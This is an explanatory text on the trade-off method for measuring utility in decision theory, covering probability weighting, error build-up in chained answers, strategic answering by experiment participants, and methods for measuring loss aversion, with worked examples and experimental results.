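The two clients give very different answers, and the analyst cannot tell from x1 alone whether a client is pessimistic about the coin or has a steeply curved utility function. But both sequences are equally spaced in √x and lie on the same utility curve. The first client's steps are about $100, $134, $169 and $203. He needs more money each time for the same increase in utility, so extra money matters less to him the more he has.

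A certainty-equivalence question gives him a different utility curve. When the analyst asks what sure amount is as good as an even chance of $706 or $100, he says $288, because the sure amount must have a utility of 0.42 × 26.6 + 0.58 × 10, or about 17. The analyst, assuming expected utility, records $288 as halfway between $100 and $706 in utility. The true halfway point is $334, which the trade-off method finds as x2.

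### When the cancellation fails

The client has to give the event the same weight in every question. Using the same coin or the same wording helps, but if the event is in the news, the client could come to think it more or less likely during the interview. Such a change is a bigger problem for the method than a mistaken opinion that stays the same throughout.

In prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, weights also depend on which outcome is better. To keep the weights constant, the gauge outcomes must therefore both lie below the whole sequence or both lie above it. In the example they are $25 and $64, both below the sequence's starting value of $100.

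The method can give the wrong utilities if the analyst keeps the same gauge outcomes but starts the sequence at $0. For the first two questions, tails brings the better outcome in both lotteries, so the client gives heads a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.42. Later, heads brings the better outcome, first in one lottery and then in both. His answers are about $5, $19, $50, $119 and $226. In units of √x, the steps between them are 2.2, 2.2, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.1. An analyst who assumes that the steps are equal gives $50 a utility of 0.6 on a scale from $0 to $226, but the true figure is 0.47. Probability weighting has again made utility look more curved than it is. Someone who followed expected utility would take equal steps from either starting point.

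Under prospect theory, Wakker and Deneffe also require the outcomes in the sequence to be all gains or all losses. The simplest way to meet this condition is to use only gains or only losses throughout. If a sequence ran from losses into gains, λ would multiply the early differences in utility but not the later ones, so the steps would change size at the reference point. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extend the method to sequences that include both gains and losses.

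The method works the same way when all the outcomes are losses as it does for gains. Economists usually assumed that each further loss hurts more than the last, while psychologists had found that it hurts less. Fennema and van Assen (1998) tested this with the trade-off method in *Measuring the Utility of Losses by Means of the Tradeoff Method*, and their results supported the psychologists.

It may seem that loss aversion could enter through a shift in the reference point, as it does in probability-equivalence questions. The client might treat the $100 in the first question as the normal outcome and compare everything else with it. Prospect theory's formula for mixed lotteries then gives

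w+(p) × [u(x1) − u(x0)] = λ × w−(1 − p) × [u(R) − u(r)].

If x1 becomes the normal outcome in the second question, the right-hand side stays the same, so the next step is equally large. With the 1992 parameters, each of the client's steps is 7.3 units of utility instead of 4.1, but the steps are still equal. Using $64 as the reference point throughout gives the same steps. Loss aversion distorts the measured utilities only if the client changes how he frames the questions partway through the sequence.

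In practice, the client must also be able to find an outcome that matches. This is easy with money, where one can always add a few dollars, but harder with a handful of distinct health states, because none may lie at the right distance above x1. The derivation works for any kind of outcome, but Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method needs a rich supply of them. The probability-equivalence method needs only a rich supply of probabilities, which they consider more convenient.

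### Choosing the gauge, the steps and the event

The difference between the gauge outcomes determines the size of the steps. If the analyst replaces $64 with $36, the gap between the gauge outcomes shrinks from 3 units of utility to 1. The client's answers are then about $130, $163, $200 and $241, so three steps now cover the range that one covered before. Small steps trace the curve in more detail, but they take more questions to cover the same range. An analyst who stops early may also miss the curvature, since almost any utility function looks straight over a short interval.

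The event's probability also affects the size of the steps, even though it drops out of the calculation. With the 1992 weights, the client's fourth answer would be about $1,540 instead of $706 if the coin were replaced by an event with a 25% chance, and about $366 if the event had a 75% chance. An analyst who wants short steps can therefore attach the sequence to the likelier event.

The analyst cannot know in advance where the sequence will end, because that depends on the client's weights and utilities. The analyst can instead fix the upper end by working from the top down. The analyst starts with a lottery that pays the highest outcome on heads and r on tails, and asks what lower outcome on heads would make the lottery equally good if tails paid R. The client in the example would go from $706 to $503, $334, $200 and $100. The next answer would be about $42, which lies between the gauge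 outcomes, so the analyst would have to end the sequence at $100. Working from the top makes sense when outcomes have a natural ceiling, as years of life do.

The trade-off method takes one more question than the standard methods to measure the same number of utilities, because its first answer only sets the size of the step. The standard methods get their scale by assuming that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. An analyst who assumes a particular kind of utility curve, such as a power of the amount, needs only a few answers to determine its shape.

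Comparing two lotteries is also harder than comparing a lottery with a sure outcome, as participants in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments found at first. Wakker and Deneffe expected the questions to become easier with practice, because the gauge outcomes never change and the client only has to judge what gain under one event makes up for a fixed loss under the other. But this repetition lets a client avoid thinking by adding the same amount every time, which makes utility look like a straight line. Each question also uses the previous answer, so errors can build up.

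Natural events such as elections feel less artificial than coin tosses and suit people who are uncomfortable with probabilities. Wakker and Deneffe cite a 1972 experiment by Dyckman and Salomon in which the utility curves from random devices, such as coloured chips in a box, differed from those from simulated real decisions and usually showed more caution. Still, Wakker and Deneffe expected the trade-off method to work best with stated probabilities for most people.

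A natural event can also change what the outcomes are worth. For example, an extra thousand dollars may matter more to someone in a recession than in a boom. If the event is a recession, the method still produces equal steps in utility, but it is the utility of money in a recession. If the analyst repeats the procedure with a boom as the event and finds a clearly different curve, that is evidence that utility depends on the event.

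### Years of life and amounts of money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on years of life and on money, and compared it with the two standard questions. They withheld probabilities in the trade-off questions to test the method under difficult conditions. In both experiments, small groups spent about 20 minutes filling in paper questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

The life-duration experiment involved 15 doctoral students in economics, 15 psychology students and 24 medical residents. They imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases, and had to choose an operation before finding out which disease they had. If it was the first disease, the common operation gave five years of life and a new operation gave two. If it was the second, the common operation gave six years, and participants stated how many years the new operation would have to give to make the two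 operations equally good overall. That number then replaced the six, and they repeated the task until they had given four answers.

Most participants asked how likely each disease was. The experimenters told them that about 66% of people with these symptoms had the first disease, but that those people were usually older and that the figure for young people was probably lower. They gave no further information.

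Forty-one people gave usable answers to the whole series. Their average sequence started at 6 years and rose to 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so later years appeared to be worth less. Most of the evidence comes from the last step, which was longer than the one before it for 20 people and shorter for 2. The two earlier comparisons were closer, at 17 to 9 and 18 to 10.

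Each participant then answered certainty-equivalence questions with even chances over the same range, from 6 years to that person's own x4. If everyone followed expected utility, these answers would match x1, x2 and x3. The average answers were lower, at 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, and all three differences were statistically significant. Nineteen people gave lower certainty equivalents at all three points, and 6 gave higher ones at all three.

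Twenty of the participants also answered probability-equivalence questions. They were offered a gamble between living x4 years and living 6 years, and stated what chance of x4 would make it as good as living x1, x2 or x3 years for certain. Expected utility predicts answers of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the average answers were about 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Fourteen of the 20 participants gave answers above the prediction at all three points, and none gave answers at or below it at all three.

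In the money experiment, 14 finance researchers in Mannheim and 28 economics students in Maastricht imagined investing in a foreign country before an election. The sequence of outcomes if one candidate won started at 100,000 German marks or Dutch guilders, and the gauge outcomes if the other won were 10,000 and 80,000. The students asked for much larger amounts than the researchers. Their fourth answer averaged about 1.13 million guilders, compared with the researchers' 709,000 marks. To combine the groups and compare money with years of life, Wakker and Deneffe expressed each answer as a fraction of the distance from that person's x0 to x4. On this scale, a straight utility function gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the first three answers, and lower numbers in the first two rows of the table mean a more curved function.

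| | Years of life | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off answers x1, x2, x3 | 0.227, 0.458, 0.695 | 0.238, 0.475, 0.730 |
| Certainty equivalents for utilities 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.177, 0.392, 0.630 | 0.216, 0.462, 0.697 |
| Chance of x4 as good as a sure x1, x2, x3 | 0.535, 0.698, 0.875 | 0.358, 0.563, 0.793 |

For money, the certainty equivalents were slightly below the trade-off answers, but none of the differences was significant. The probability-equivalence answers again exceeded the predictions of expected utility at all three points.

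With the two standard methods, people were significantly more cautious in the life-duration experiment than in the money experiment. Under expected utility, this suggests that their utility is more curved for years of life than for money. But their answers to the trade-off method did not differ significantly between the two experiments. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that utility had similar curvature over these ranges of life-years and money, and that people were more cautious about life-years because they departed further from expected utility. They regarded the similar curvature as a coincidence of the ranges they had chosen.

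The averages give some support to this interpretation. People found 15.2 years as good as an even chance of the best and worst outcomes, and their trade-off answers imply that 15.2 years had a utility of about 0.42 on a scale from x0 to x4. This matches the weight that Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters give to an even chance. The same rough calculation for money gives about 0.49, close to the undistorted 0.5. But prospect theory usually has one weighting function for all gains, so it doesn't explain why an even chance should have a lower weight for life-years than for money. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that the certainty effect is stronger for life-years, but this doesn't explain why the two differ.

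Probability weighting alone also cannot explain the probability-equivalence answers. With the 1992 weights and a reference point at the worst outcome, people should name a chance of only about 0.18 for x1, but the averages were 0.54 and 0.36. Scale compatibility and loss aversion could each explain part of the gap, but the experiments were not designed to separate them.

The evidence for similar curvature is weaker than the evidence that the methods disagree. With about 40 people in each experiment, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Sixteen participants across the two experiments gave equally spaced trade-off answers. Some may have had straight utility functions, but others may have simply added the same amount each time, which would make the two curves look more alike. The trade-off questions always came first because the other questions depended on the answers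 to them, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the disagreement between methods.

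## Catching errors in chained answers

The trade-off method cancels a bias that affects every answer equally, but it does not cancel random mistakes. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so a mistake in an early answer shifts all the later ones. People may also take shortcuts, misunderstand the task or, if an experimenter pays them for their choices, give false answers on purpose. Some of these faults are visible in the answers, and a few extra questions can expose others.

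### How errors build up

Wakker and Deneffe remark that the error in the ninth answer should be about three times the error in the first, if the errors are independent and equally large on average. To see why, let d be the step in utility that a client would take if he made no mistakes, and let e1, e2 and so on be his errors, measured in utility. His first answer has a utility of u(x0) + d + e1. The second question starts from that answer, so his second error comes on top of the first. After j answers,

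u(xj) = u(x0) + j × d + e1 + e2 + … + ej.

Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly offset each other. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical error after j answers is √j times as large as after one. After nine answers, it is three times as large.

In dollars, the error grows faster if utility is concave. The client whose utility is √x should answer $200, $334, $503 and $706. Suppose he answers $210 to the first question and makes no other mistakes. That answer is 0.35 units of utility too high, and so is each later one. His fourth answer is then about $725, which is $19 too high, because the same gain in utility takes more dollars at that level. By the ninth answer, the typical error in dollars would be ten times as large as in the first.

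The error in the utility curve is much smaller than these amounts suggest. The analyst gives the first three answers utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their true utilities, on a scale from 0 at $100 to 1 at $725, are 0.265, 0.510 and 0.755. Only the first step has the wrong length, and the later answers have moved along the same curve.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, works out the errors in the utilities that the analyst records. Once the analyst sets u(x0) = 0 and u(xn) = 1, neither end can be wrong, and the error is largest in the middle. The variance of the utility of xj is

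j × (1 − j/n) × σ² / w²,

where σ² is the variance of the client's error in comparing two lotteries and w is the weight he gives the event. The division by w appears because only the payment under that event can make up for a misjudgement of the whole lottery. For a sequence of nine steps, the typical errors in multiples of σ/w are:

| | x1 | x3 | x5 | x7 | x9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from x0 in utility | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
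| Recorded utility, both ends fixed | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

Wakker and Deneffe's remark concerns the first row and Blavatskyy's result the second, so both can be right. The formula also implies that dividing the same range into more steps makes the utilities less accurate. With 16 steps, the error in the middle is twice as large as with four. Using a more likely event reduces the error. With the 1992 weights, replacing a 50% chance with a 75% chance reduces it by about a quarter, provided the analyst moves the gauge outcomes further apart to keep the steps the same length.

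For long sequences, Blavatskyy recommends using a short trade-off sequence to find a probability that the client weights at one half, then halving utility intervals with certainty-equivalence questions at that probability. If all types of question are equally prone to error, this is the most accurate of the procedures he compares for 19 or more outcomes when w is at most one half. The threshold is 11 outcomes when w is at most one third, and 64 when w is at most two thirds. The trade-off experiments he reviews measured at most six outcomes.

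These figures are derived algebraically and assume that errors are independent. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, tested a version of that assumption by having 138 students make the same choices three times. One bet was fairly safe, with a 65% or 90% chance of £10, and the other offered a 25% chance of £40. The students' choices implied more noise in how they valued the riskier bet when the alternatives were sure amounts, but more noise for the safer bet when the alternatives were small chances of £60. The size of the error therefore depends on what people compare. In a trade-off sequence, the amounts on heads rise while the gauge outcomes stay the same, so later errors may well differ in size from earlier ones, and the factor of three is only a rough guide. Noise may even account for some apparent probability weighting, since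 Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, shows that randomly varying expected-utility preferences can mimic it.

### Adding the same amount each time

In Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 16 of the 81 people gave equally spaced answers. They may have had linear utility functions, or they may just have been adding the same amount each time, which was easy because they could see their earlier answers on a separate sheet.

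The certainty-equivalence questions offered a similar shortcut. Twenty people answered them with the average payoff, including 12 of the 16 who had given equal steps. Someone with a straight utility function who underweighted even chances would not give the average. The answers of these 12 people are therefore consistent either with straight utility and undistorted weights or with simply calculating the average.

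Real money does not seem to remove the pattern. In *Prince*, Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021) ran the trade-off method with 80 students in Rotterdam, some of whom played a choice for real money. In each of three sequences, about 20% of the students gave perfectly equal steps, the same share as in the earlier experiments with hypothetical choices.

If some of these people were just adding a constant to each answer, they make average utility look straighter than it is. For the √x client, x2 lies 39% of the way from x0 to x4. If one person in five adds a constant and the rest answer like him, the average rises to 41%. To check whether a particular client is adding, the analyst can hide his earlier answers and replace the request for an amount with a series of choices. A client with straight utility should still produce equal steps.

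### People who cannot complete the sequence

Wakker and Deneffe dropped 13 of the 54 participants in their life-duration experiment. These included one who said he could not answer the questions, three who left some blank, and five whose answers implied they preferred fewer years of life to more. Wakker and Deneffe blamed the high exclusion rate partly on the chained design, which gives people several chances to contradict themselves, and partly on their own tests for such contradictions. In the money experiment they dropped six of 42 people, five for the same kind of contradiction and one for incomplete answers.

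The other four of the 13 understood the task, but no length of life was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Leaving these four out biases the averages downward, because they had given the highest answers. Wakker and Deneffe therefore recalculated the averages after also leaving out the four people with the lowest answers. The average fourth answer rose from 31.5 to about 33 years, but the shape of the sequence hardly changed, with x2 at 43% of the way from x0 to x4 before and 42% after.

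Placing the gauge outcomes closer together would have kept the four participants in the sample. But most participants were about 25, and Wakker and Deneffe wanted the four steps to cover enough of the remaining lifespan to show any curvature. An analyst who interviews one client at a time can avoid this dilemma by starting again with smaller steps and asking more questions.

### When overstating pays

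The participants in Wakker and Deneffe's experiments had nothing to gain by lying, since all their choices were hypothetical. Experimental economists usually prefer to pay participants for one question, drawn at random at the end. If the question asks for an amount, they often also draw a random sum Y. The participant gets the lottery that pays Y on heads if Y is at least the amount she stated, and the other lottery if it is lower. In a single question of this kind, she does best by telling the truth.

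In a chain of questions, answering honestly may not be her best strategy. Suppose her true x1 is $200 but she says $400. If the experimenter pays for the first question and Y falls between $200 and $400, she gets the lottery she likes less. But the second question now offers her $400 on heads and $64 on tails, instead of the $200 and $64 she would have been offered after an honest answer. The later questions also become better for her. The economist Glenn Harrison pointed out this problem in 1986.

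If the √x client overstated x1 in this way and then told the truth, he would answer $400, $583, $800 and $1,052. The first step is $300 and the next three are $183, $217 and $252. He gains nothing by overstating the last answer, because no later question uses it. Strategic answers should therefore lengthen the early steps relative to the last one and make utility look less concave than it is, or even convex.

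One solution is to fix all the questions in advance, so that no answer can change a later question. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates the same 100 pairs of lotteries and paid each of them for one choice drawn at random. But they had to estimate utility by fitting models with an assumed shape, which the trade-off method avoids.

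Another solution is to hide the chain from participants. A computer can mix several sequences together, or choose each question by a rule too complicated for people to exploit. Johnson and colleagues object that participants then cannot see for themselves that truthful answers are in their interest, and must trust the experimenter. Some may also believe they can influence the questions when they cannot.

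Prince, the method Johnson and colleagues propose, fixes the real choice before the first question. Each participant draws a sealed envelope that describes two complete options and keeps it until the end. Her answers are instructions to the experimenter about which option to give her. They cannot change what is in the envelope, so overstating x1 cannot help her and may lead the experimenter to give her the option she likes less. The experimenters have to guess in advance which options the chain will produce, so an envelope may contain a choice that her answers do not cover, in which case she chooses on the spot. This happened with one of the nine envelopes opened in their trade-off experiment.

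It is unclear how often people overstate when they can. Johnson and colleagues compared their 80 students with 54 others who answered hypothetical trade-off questions. The hypothetical answers were noisier and implied somewhat more concave utility in two of the three sequences, but the overall results were similar. This suggests that hypothetical questions are a tolerable substitute for paid ones. The comparison does not measure strategic answering, because neither group had a reason to overstate and no third group answered the chained questions under ordinary random payment.

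### Stating an amount or choosing

The analyst can ask the client to state the amount that makes two lotteries equally good, which researchers call matching. Alternatively, the analyst can narrow the amount down by offering a series of choices. Matching is quick and gives an exact figure. Choices are more familiar, but they take longer and yield only an interval. If the amount lies between $100 and $500, six choices that each halve the remaining range will narrow it to an interval of about $6. A sequence of four answers then takes 24 choices.

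Choices also make adding and overstating harder, because the client never names a number. But one mistaken choice can greatly distort the result. If the true amount is $200 and the client makes a mistake when the analyst tries $300, the search continues between $300 and $500. Each later choice then lowers the top of the range, and the search ends just above $300. When an answer falls very close to a limit set by an earlier choice, the analyst therefore has reason to repeat that choice.

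Johnson and colleagues found almost no conflict between matching and choice when they used their envelopes, although many experiments have found that the two methods give conflicting results. Students who stated a value for a university mug gave an average of €3.19, and others who chose from a list of prices gave €3.61, a difference that chance could easily explain. When 80 students valued a box of chocolates both ways, the averages were €3.31 and €3.26. Only one of 119 choice lists contained a switch in the wrong direction, compared with about 10% in similar studies.

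These were separate questions about the price of a mug or some chocolate, so they are only indirect evidence about chained comparisons of lotteries. Envelopes also don't guarantee that people understand their choices. In another experiment, students chose twice between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better once they took the probabilities into account. On average, they picked the worse lottery 1.42 times with ordinary random payment and once with the envelopes, which is no better than tossing a coin.

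### Questions that test the sequence

The simplest check is to ask the client the same question again later. This measures how noisy his answers are and can reveal whether the weight he gives the event has drifted, but it cannot detect a bias that affects both answers in the same way.

Wakker and Deneffe suggest several stronger checks. The first uses new gauge outcomes. With the √x client, the analyst could pay $36 on tails in one lottery and ask what payment on tails in the other would make

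(x1, p; $36) and (x0, p; that payment)

equally good. He says $81. The same $36 and $81 should then balance every other step, so that $706 with $36 is as good as $503 with $81. If he had misstated x1 as $210, this check would expose the mistake. The first step would be too long, so the new gauge would be too wide, and he would ask for too much at every later step ($360 instead of $347, for example). Errors that all point the same way therefore suggest a fault in the first answer.

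A second check covers two steps of the sequence at a time. The client finds $334 on heads and $4 on tails as good as $100 on heads and $64 on tails. The same gauge outcomes, $4 and $64, should then balance the jumps from $200 to $503 and from $334 to $706. The analyst can also build the sequence on tails instead of heads, or start from the top and work down.

All the gauge outcomes above lie below the sequence, which keeps the weights constant under prospect theory. Expected utility and prospect theory therefore both predict that the checks will succeed, and a failure points to noise, a misunderstanding or a change in weights. To test expected utility alone, the analyst has to place the gauge outcomes inside the sequence. If one lottery pays $250 on tails, the client needs about $464 on tails in the other to balance the step from $100 to $200 on heads. Expected utility predicts that the same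 tails payoffs will balance the step from $503 to $706. Under prospect theory, however, the weight on heads falls from 0.58 to 0.42 because heads brings the worse outcome in the first comparison and the better one in the second, so the client asks for about $920 instead of $706.

| Check | Expected utility predicts success | Prospect theory predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | Yes | Yes |
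| New gauge outcomes or two-step jump, ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence from the top down, ranking unchanged | Yes | Only if the reference point stays put |
| Gauge outcomes inside the sequence | Yes | No |

In the top-down check, the analyst should compare the two utility curves, not the individual amounts. If the client treats the latest outcome on heads as normal, then with the 1992 parameters his steps are 7.3 units of utility on the way up but only 2.5 on the way down. The amounts will not match, even though each sequence is equally spaced in utility.

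### Accepting, repeating or discarding a sequence

When a check fails, Wakker and Deneffe would have the analyst show the client the inconsistency and ask him to resolve it. They say that expected utility fails as a description when the deviations are "too large", but they give no cut-off. For a sequence of four to six steps, a workable procedure is:

1. Begin with practice choices. If the client's answers imply that he prefers less to more, explain the task again, and discard the sequence if this continues.
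2. If the amounts run out of range, start again with gauge outcomes that are closer together.
3. Repeat the first question and one from the middle, with the earlier answers hidden. Accept differences of less than half a step. (If the √x client overstated x1 by about half a step, his first step would look as long as his second, which would hide the curvature.) If a difference is larger, ask a third time. When the first answer was at fault, drop x0 and keep the rest, which is still equally spaced. When a later answer was at fault, redo the sequence from that point.
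4. Test a middle step and the last step with new gauge outcomes that leave the ranking unchanged. If both answers are off in the same direction, go back to the first question. If they are off in different directions by more than half a step, run a second sequence, and discard both if their utility curves clearly disagree.
5. If all the steps are equal, measure two of them again through choices. Accept the straight line if it survives.
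6. Keep a sequence that fails only when the gauge outcomes lie inside it, because probability weighting produces that failure even when the measured utilities are correct.

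## Measuring probability weights and loss aversion

If a standard sequence passes these checks, the analyst can also use it to measure how the client weights probabilities. The trade-off method was designed to measure utility without these weights, but the analyst can find one of them by asking one more question. Measuring loss aversion takes more work because the analyst has to put gains and losses on a common scale.

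### Reading weights off a sequence

Suppose the outcomes x0 to xn are all gains. The analyst offers xj for certain, or a lottery that gives xn with probability p and x0 otherwise, and looks for the p that makes them equally good. Under prospect theory,

w+(p) × u(xn) + [1 − w+(p)] × u(x0) = u(xj).

Solving for the weight gives

w+(p) = [u(xj) − u(x0)] / [u(xn) − u(x0)] = j/n,

since xj lies j equal steps above x0, and xn lies n steps above it.

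The √x client's sequence was $100, $200, $334, $503 and $706. If he weights probabilities by the 1992 function, he finds $334 as good as a 65% chance of $706 with $100 otherwise. The sequence rises in four equal steps of utility and $334 is two steps up, so w+(0.65) is 0.5. He finds $200 as good as the same lottery when the chance of $706 is about 18%, and $503 as good when it is about 93%, so those probabilities have weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The analyst has found three points on the weighting curve without assuming a formula for it.

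Three points reveal little about very small probabilities. Under the 1992 function, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055, so the sequence would need about 18 steps for its first step to match that chance. It is easier to fix the probability, ask for the sure amount that the client finds equally good, and interpolate. The client finds $288 as good as an even chance of $706 or $100. That is 66% of the way from $200 to $334, so its utility on the scale from x0 to x4, and therefore w+(0.5), is about 0.41. The correct figure is 0.42.

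Errors in the sequence carry over, but they have little effect here. For example, if the client had said $210 instead of $200 in his first answer, the analyst would record a weight of 0.5 when the true weight was 0.51.

A shift in the reference point causes a larger error, because the analyst measures the weight with a probability-equivalence question. If the client treats the sure $334 as already his, he asks for a 79% chance of $706 instead of a 65% chance, assuming λ = 2.25. The analyst then concludes that w+(0.79) is 0.5, although it is 0.60. Wakker and Deneffe's life-duration answers may contain this error. If their averages were read as weights, a 54% chance would have a weight of only 0.25, compared with about 0.44 under the 1992 function. Asking for a sure amount instead avoids this particular error if people judge the lottery from zero.

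In 2000, Mohammed Abdellaoui measured probability weights for choices about money without assuming a formula, and Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto did the same for medical decisions. According to *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007), both studies found a curve with the same general shape as the 1992 function. In Abdellaoui's data, the probability given a weight of one half was 0.65 for gains and 0.53 for losses, compared with 0.65 and 0.57 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Bleichrodt and Pinto also found that the build-up of errors in chained answers had a negligible effect.

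### Why gains and losses stay apart

U denotes utility with loss aversion included. It is 0 at the reference point, and its values for losses are already multiplied by λ. An analyst can run one sequence over gains and another over losses, each with equal steps in U. The size of a gain step depends on w+ and one pair of gauge outcomes, while the size of a loss step depends on w− and another pair. Neither sequence shows how many loss steps are as bad as one gain step is good, which is the comparison needed to determine λ.

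A mixed lottery connects the two scales, but a single answer also reflects the weights and the curvature of utility. Tversky and Kahneman's median student accepted an even chance of losing $100 if the other half of the gamble paid $202. With linear utility and no weighting, λ is 2.02. With the 1992 weights and powers, the same answer gives

λ = [w+(0.5) × 202^0.88] / [w−(0.5) × 100^0.88] = 1.72.

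Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring Loss Aversion under Ambiguity* that nearly all measurements of loss aversion have relied on simplifications of this kind. Most assumed linear utility and either ignored probability weighting or assumed it was the same for gains and losses.

### Linking the two by halving

The 2007 method was the first to measure the whole utility curve without any such assumption. It has four steps, with amounts in French francs:

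1. Find a probability that has a weight of one half. For losses, a short trade-off sequence starts at −1,000, with gauge outcomes of −100 and −600, and goes two equal steps down. The analyst then looks for the chance of the worst loss, with −1,000 otherwise, that is as bad as the middle loss for sure. That probability must have a weight of one half. Three similar questions find the corresponding probability for gains.
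2. Halve the losses. Set U(−100,000) = −1. A sure loss that is as bad as losing 100,000 with the probability from step 1, and nothing otherwise, has a utility of −0.5. Each further halving takes one question.
3. Link losses to gains. Take a loss A from step 2. Find a larger loss B such that an even chance of B or nothing is as bad as A. Find a gain C such that an even chance of C or B is as good as nothing. Finally, find the sure gain D that is as good as an even chance of C or nothing.
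4. Halve the gains between 0 and D, using the probability for gains from step 1.

The third step does the essential work. Its three answers imply

U(A) = w−(0.5) × U(B)

w+(0.5) × U(C) + w−(0.5) × U(B) = 0

U(D) = w+(0.5) × U(C).

Substituting the first and third lines into the second gives U(D) = −U(A). The gain D therefore adds as much utility as the loss A takes away, and the analyst doesn't need to know the weight people give to an even chance.

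For example, the woman with linear utility starts from a loss of $40 for A and names a loss of $88 for B, a gain of $214 for C and a gain of $90 for D. The ratio of D to A is 2.25, her true λ.

Abdellaoui and colleagues tried the method on 48 economics students in Cachan, near Paris. The students had a monthly income of about 8,000 francs, so the largest loss equaled a year's income. All the choices were hypothetical. An interviewer entered the answers into a computer, and sessions took about an hour. The procedure needed 27 indifference points, each reached through five to seven choices.

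The median student gave a weight of one half to a 60% chance of a gain and to a 59% chance of a loss. Twenty-six students had utility that was concave for gains and convex for losses, and only one had utility that was concave throughout. When the researchers reanalysed the answers assuming expected utility, the utility curves bent more, with the median power falling from 0.72 to 0.58 for gains and from 0.73 to 0.57 for losses.

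In one check, the researchers took four pairs of a gain and a loss that should have been equally strong in utility, and asked what chance of the gain would make each gamble just acceptable. Prospect theory predicts the same chance for all four pairs, and that chance should be 0.5 if gains and losses have the same weights, as the other answers suggested. The medians were instead 0.52 for the smallest pair, 0.60 and 0.59 for the middle ones and 0.64 for the largest, and the differences were significant. The students may have become more cautious because they now had to adjust a probability instead of an amount, or the chain of answers may have made the larger gains too small to balance their losses.

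### Assuming a curve to save questions

In 2008 Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Olivier L'Haridon proposed a shorter method based on certainty equivalents. It uses one probability for all lotteries over gains and one for all lotteries over losses, so the analyst has to estimate only one decision weight for each. The method is shorter because the analyst assumes a formula for utility, usually a power of the amount.

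To separate the curvature of utility from the probability weight, some questions must have a worse prize other than zero. Suppose a client says that $42 is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Linear utility with a weight of 0.42 fits this answer, but so does a power of 0.8 with a weight of 0.5, and their predictions would still match if the analyst replaced $100 with any other prize. For an even chance of $100 or $50, however, the first model predicts a value of $71 and the second predicts $74. Noise in a single answer can easily hide a $3 difference, which is a good reason to ask several such questions and fit the power and the weight to all of them.

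After doing the same for losses, the analyst asks for the loss that makes a mixed lottery just acceptable. The lottery's gain must have the same probability as in the gain questions, and its loss the same probability as in the loss questions, so that both weights are known and the answer gives λ. In principle five questions are enough: two for gains, two for losses and the mixed one. None of them depends on an earlier answer, so mistakes do not accumulate. But if the client's utility doesn't follow the assumed curve, the misfit distorts the estimated weights and λ.

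### A sequence that passes through zero

The method that the same three economists published in 2016 with Dennie van Dolder needs neither an assumed curve nor stated probabilities. The analyst picks an event, such as a red ball coming out of an urn, and a gain G, and asks three questions:

- What loss L makes a gamble that pays G on red and L on black exactly as good as nothing?
- What sure gain is as good as G on red and nothing on black? Call it x1.
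- What sure loss is as bad as L on black and nothing on red? Call it y1.

These are the linking questions from the 2007 method, except that the analyst starts from the gain in the mixed gamble instead of the sure loss. By the same algebra, U(x1) = −U(y1), so zero lies halfway between x1 and y1 in utility.

The woman with linear utility, for example, accepts a loss of up to $82 with an even chance and G = $200. Her x1 is $84 and her y1 is −$37, and their ratio is 2.25. An analyst who stopped after the first question and divided $200 by $82 would get 2.43.

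The trade-off method then extends the sequence in both directions. For gains, the gauge outcomes are losses. The analyst fixes one at, say, −$30 and finds the other by asking what loss on black, combined with $84 on red, is as good as −$30 on black and nothing on red. She says −$65. The analyst then asks what amount on red, combined with −$65 on black, is as good as $84 on red and −$30 on black. She says $168. For losses, the gauge outcomes are gains, and her next answer is −$75. Every gamble has a gain or zero on red and a loss or zero on black, so the decision weights stay the same throughout each half.

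The 2007 method is hard to use when probabilities are unknown, because the analyst must find an event with a weight of exactly one half. The new method works with any event whose weight stays constant.

| | Halving (2007) | Certainty equivalents (2008) | Sequence through zero (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for the whole curve | 27 in the experiment | 5 at least | 15 in the experiment |
| Points measured apart from zero and the largest loss | 19 | None, only a fitted curve | 11 |
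| Formula for utility | None | Power or similar | None |
| Questions built from earlier answers | Most | None | Most |
| Unknown probabilities | Impractical | Possible if the formula holds | Yes |

The 2016 method is probably the best default for a researcher who mainly wants λ, because its first three questions are enough to measure it. The 2008 method may still give a better curve when a client's answers are noisy and time is short, because fitting a formula averages out mistakes.

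Seventy-five economics students in Rotterdam tried the new method with a hypothetical gain of €2,000. They answered once for an urn with five red and five black balls, and once for an urn with ten balls in unknown proportions. Abdellaoui and colleagues reported the results in 2013, after removing three students whose first-stage choices were plainly inconsistent. The median student would risk losing €750 for the chance of €2,000 when the proportions were known, but only €612.50 when they were unknown. Dividing gain by loss would suggest that loss aversion rose from 2.7 to 3.3. Once the method had removed the probability weights, the median ratio of x1 to y1 was 1.86 for the known urn and 2.00 for the unknown one, and the difference was not significant. Most of the extra caution therefore came from how the students weighted probabilities for the unknown urn.

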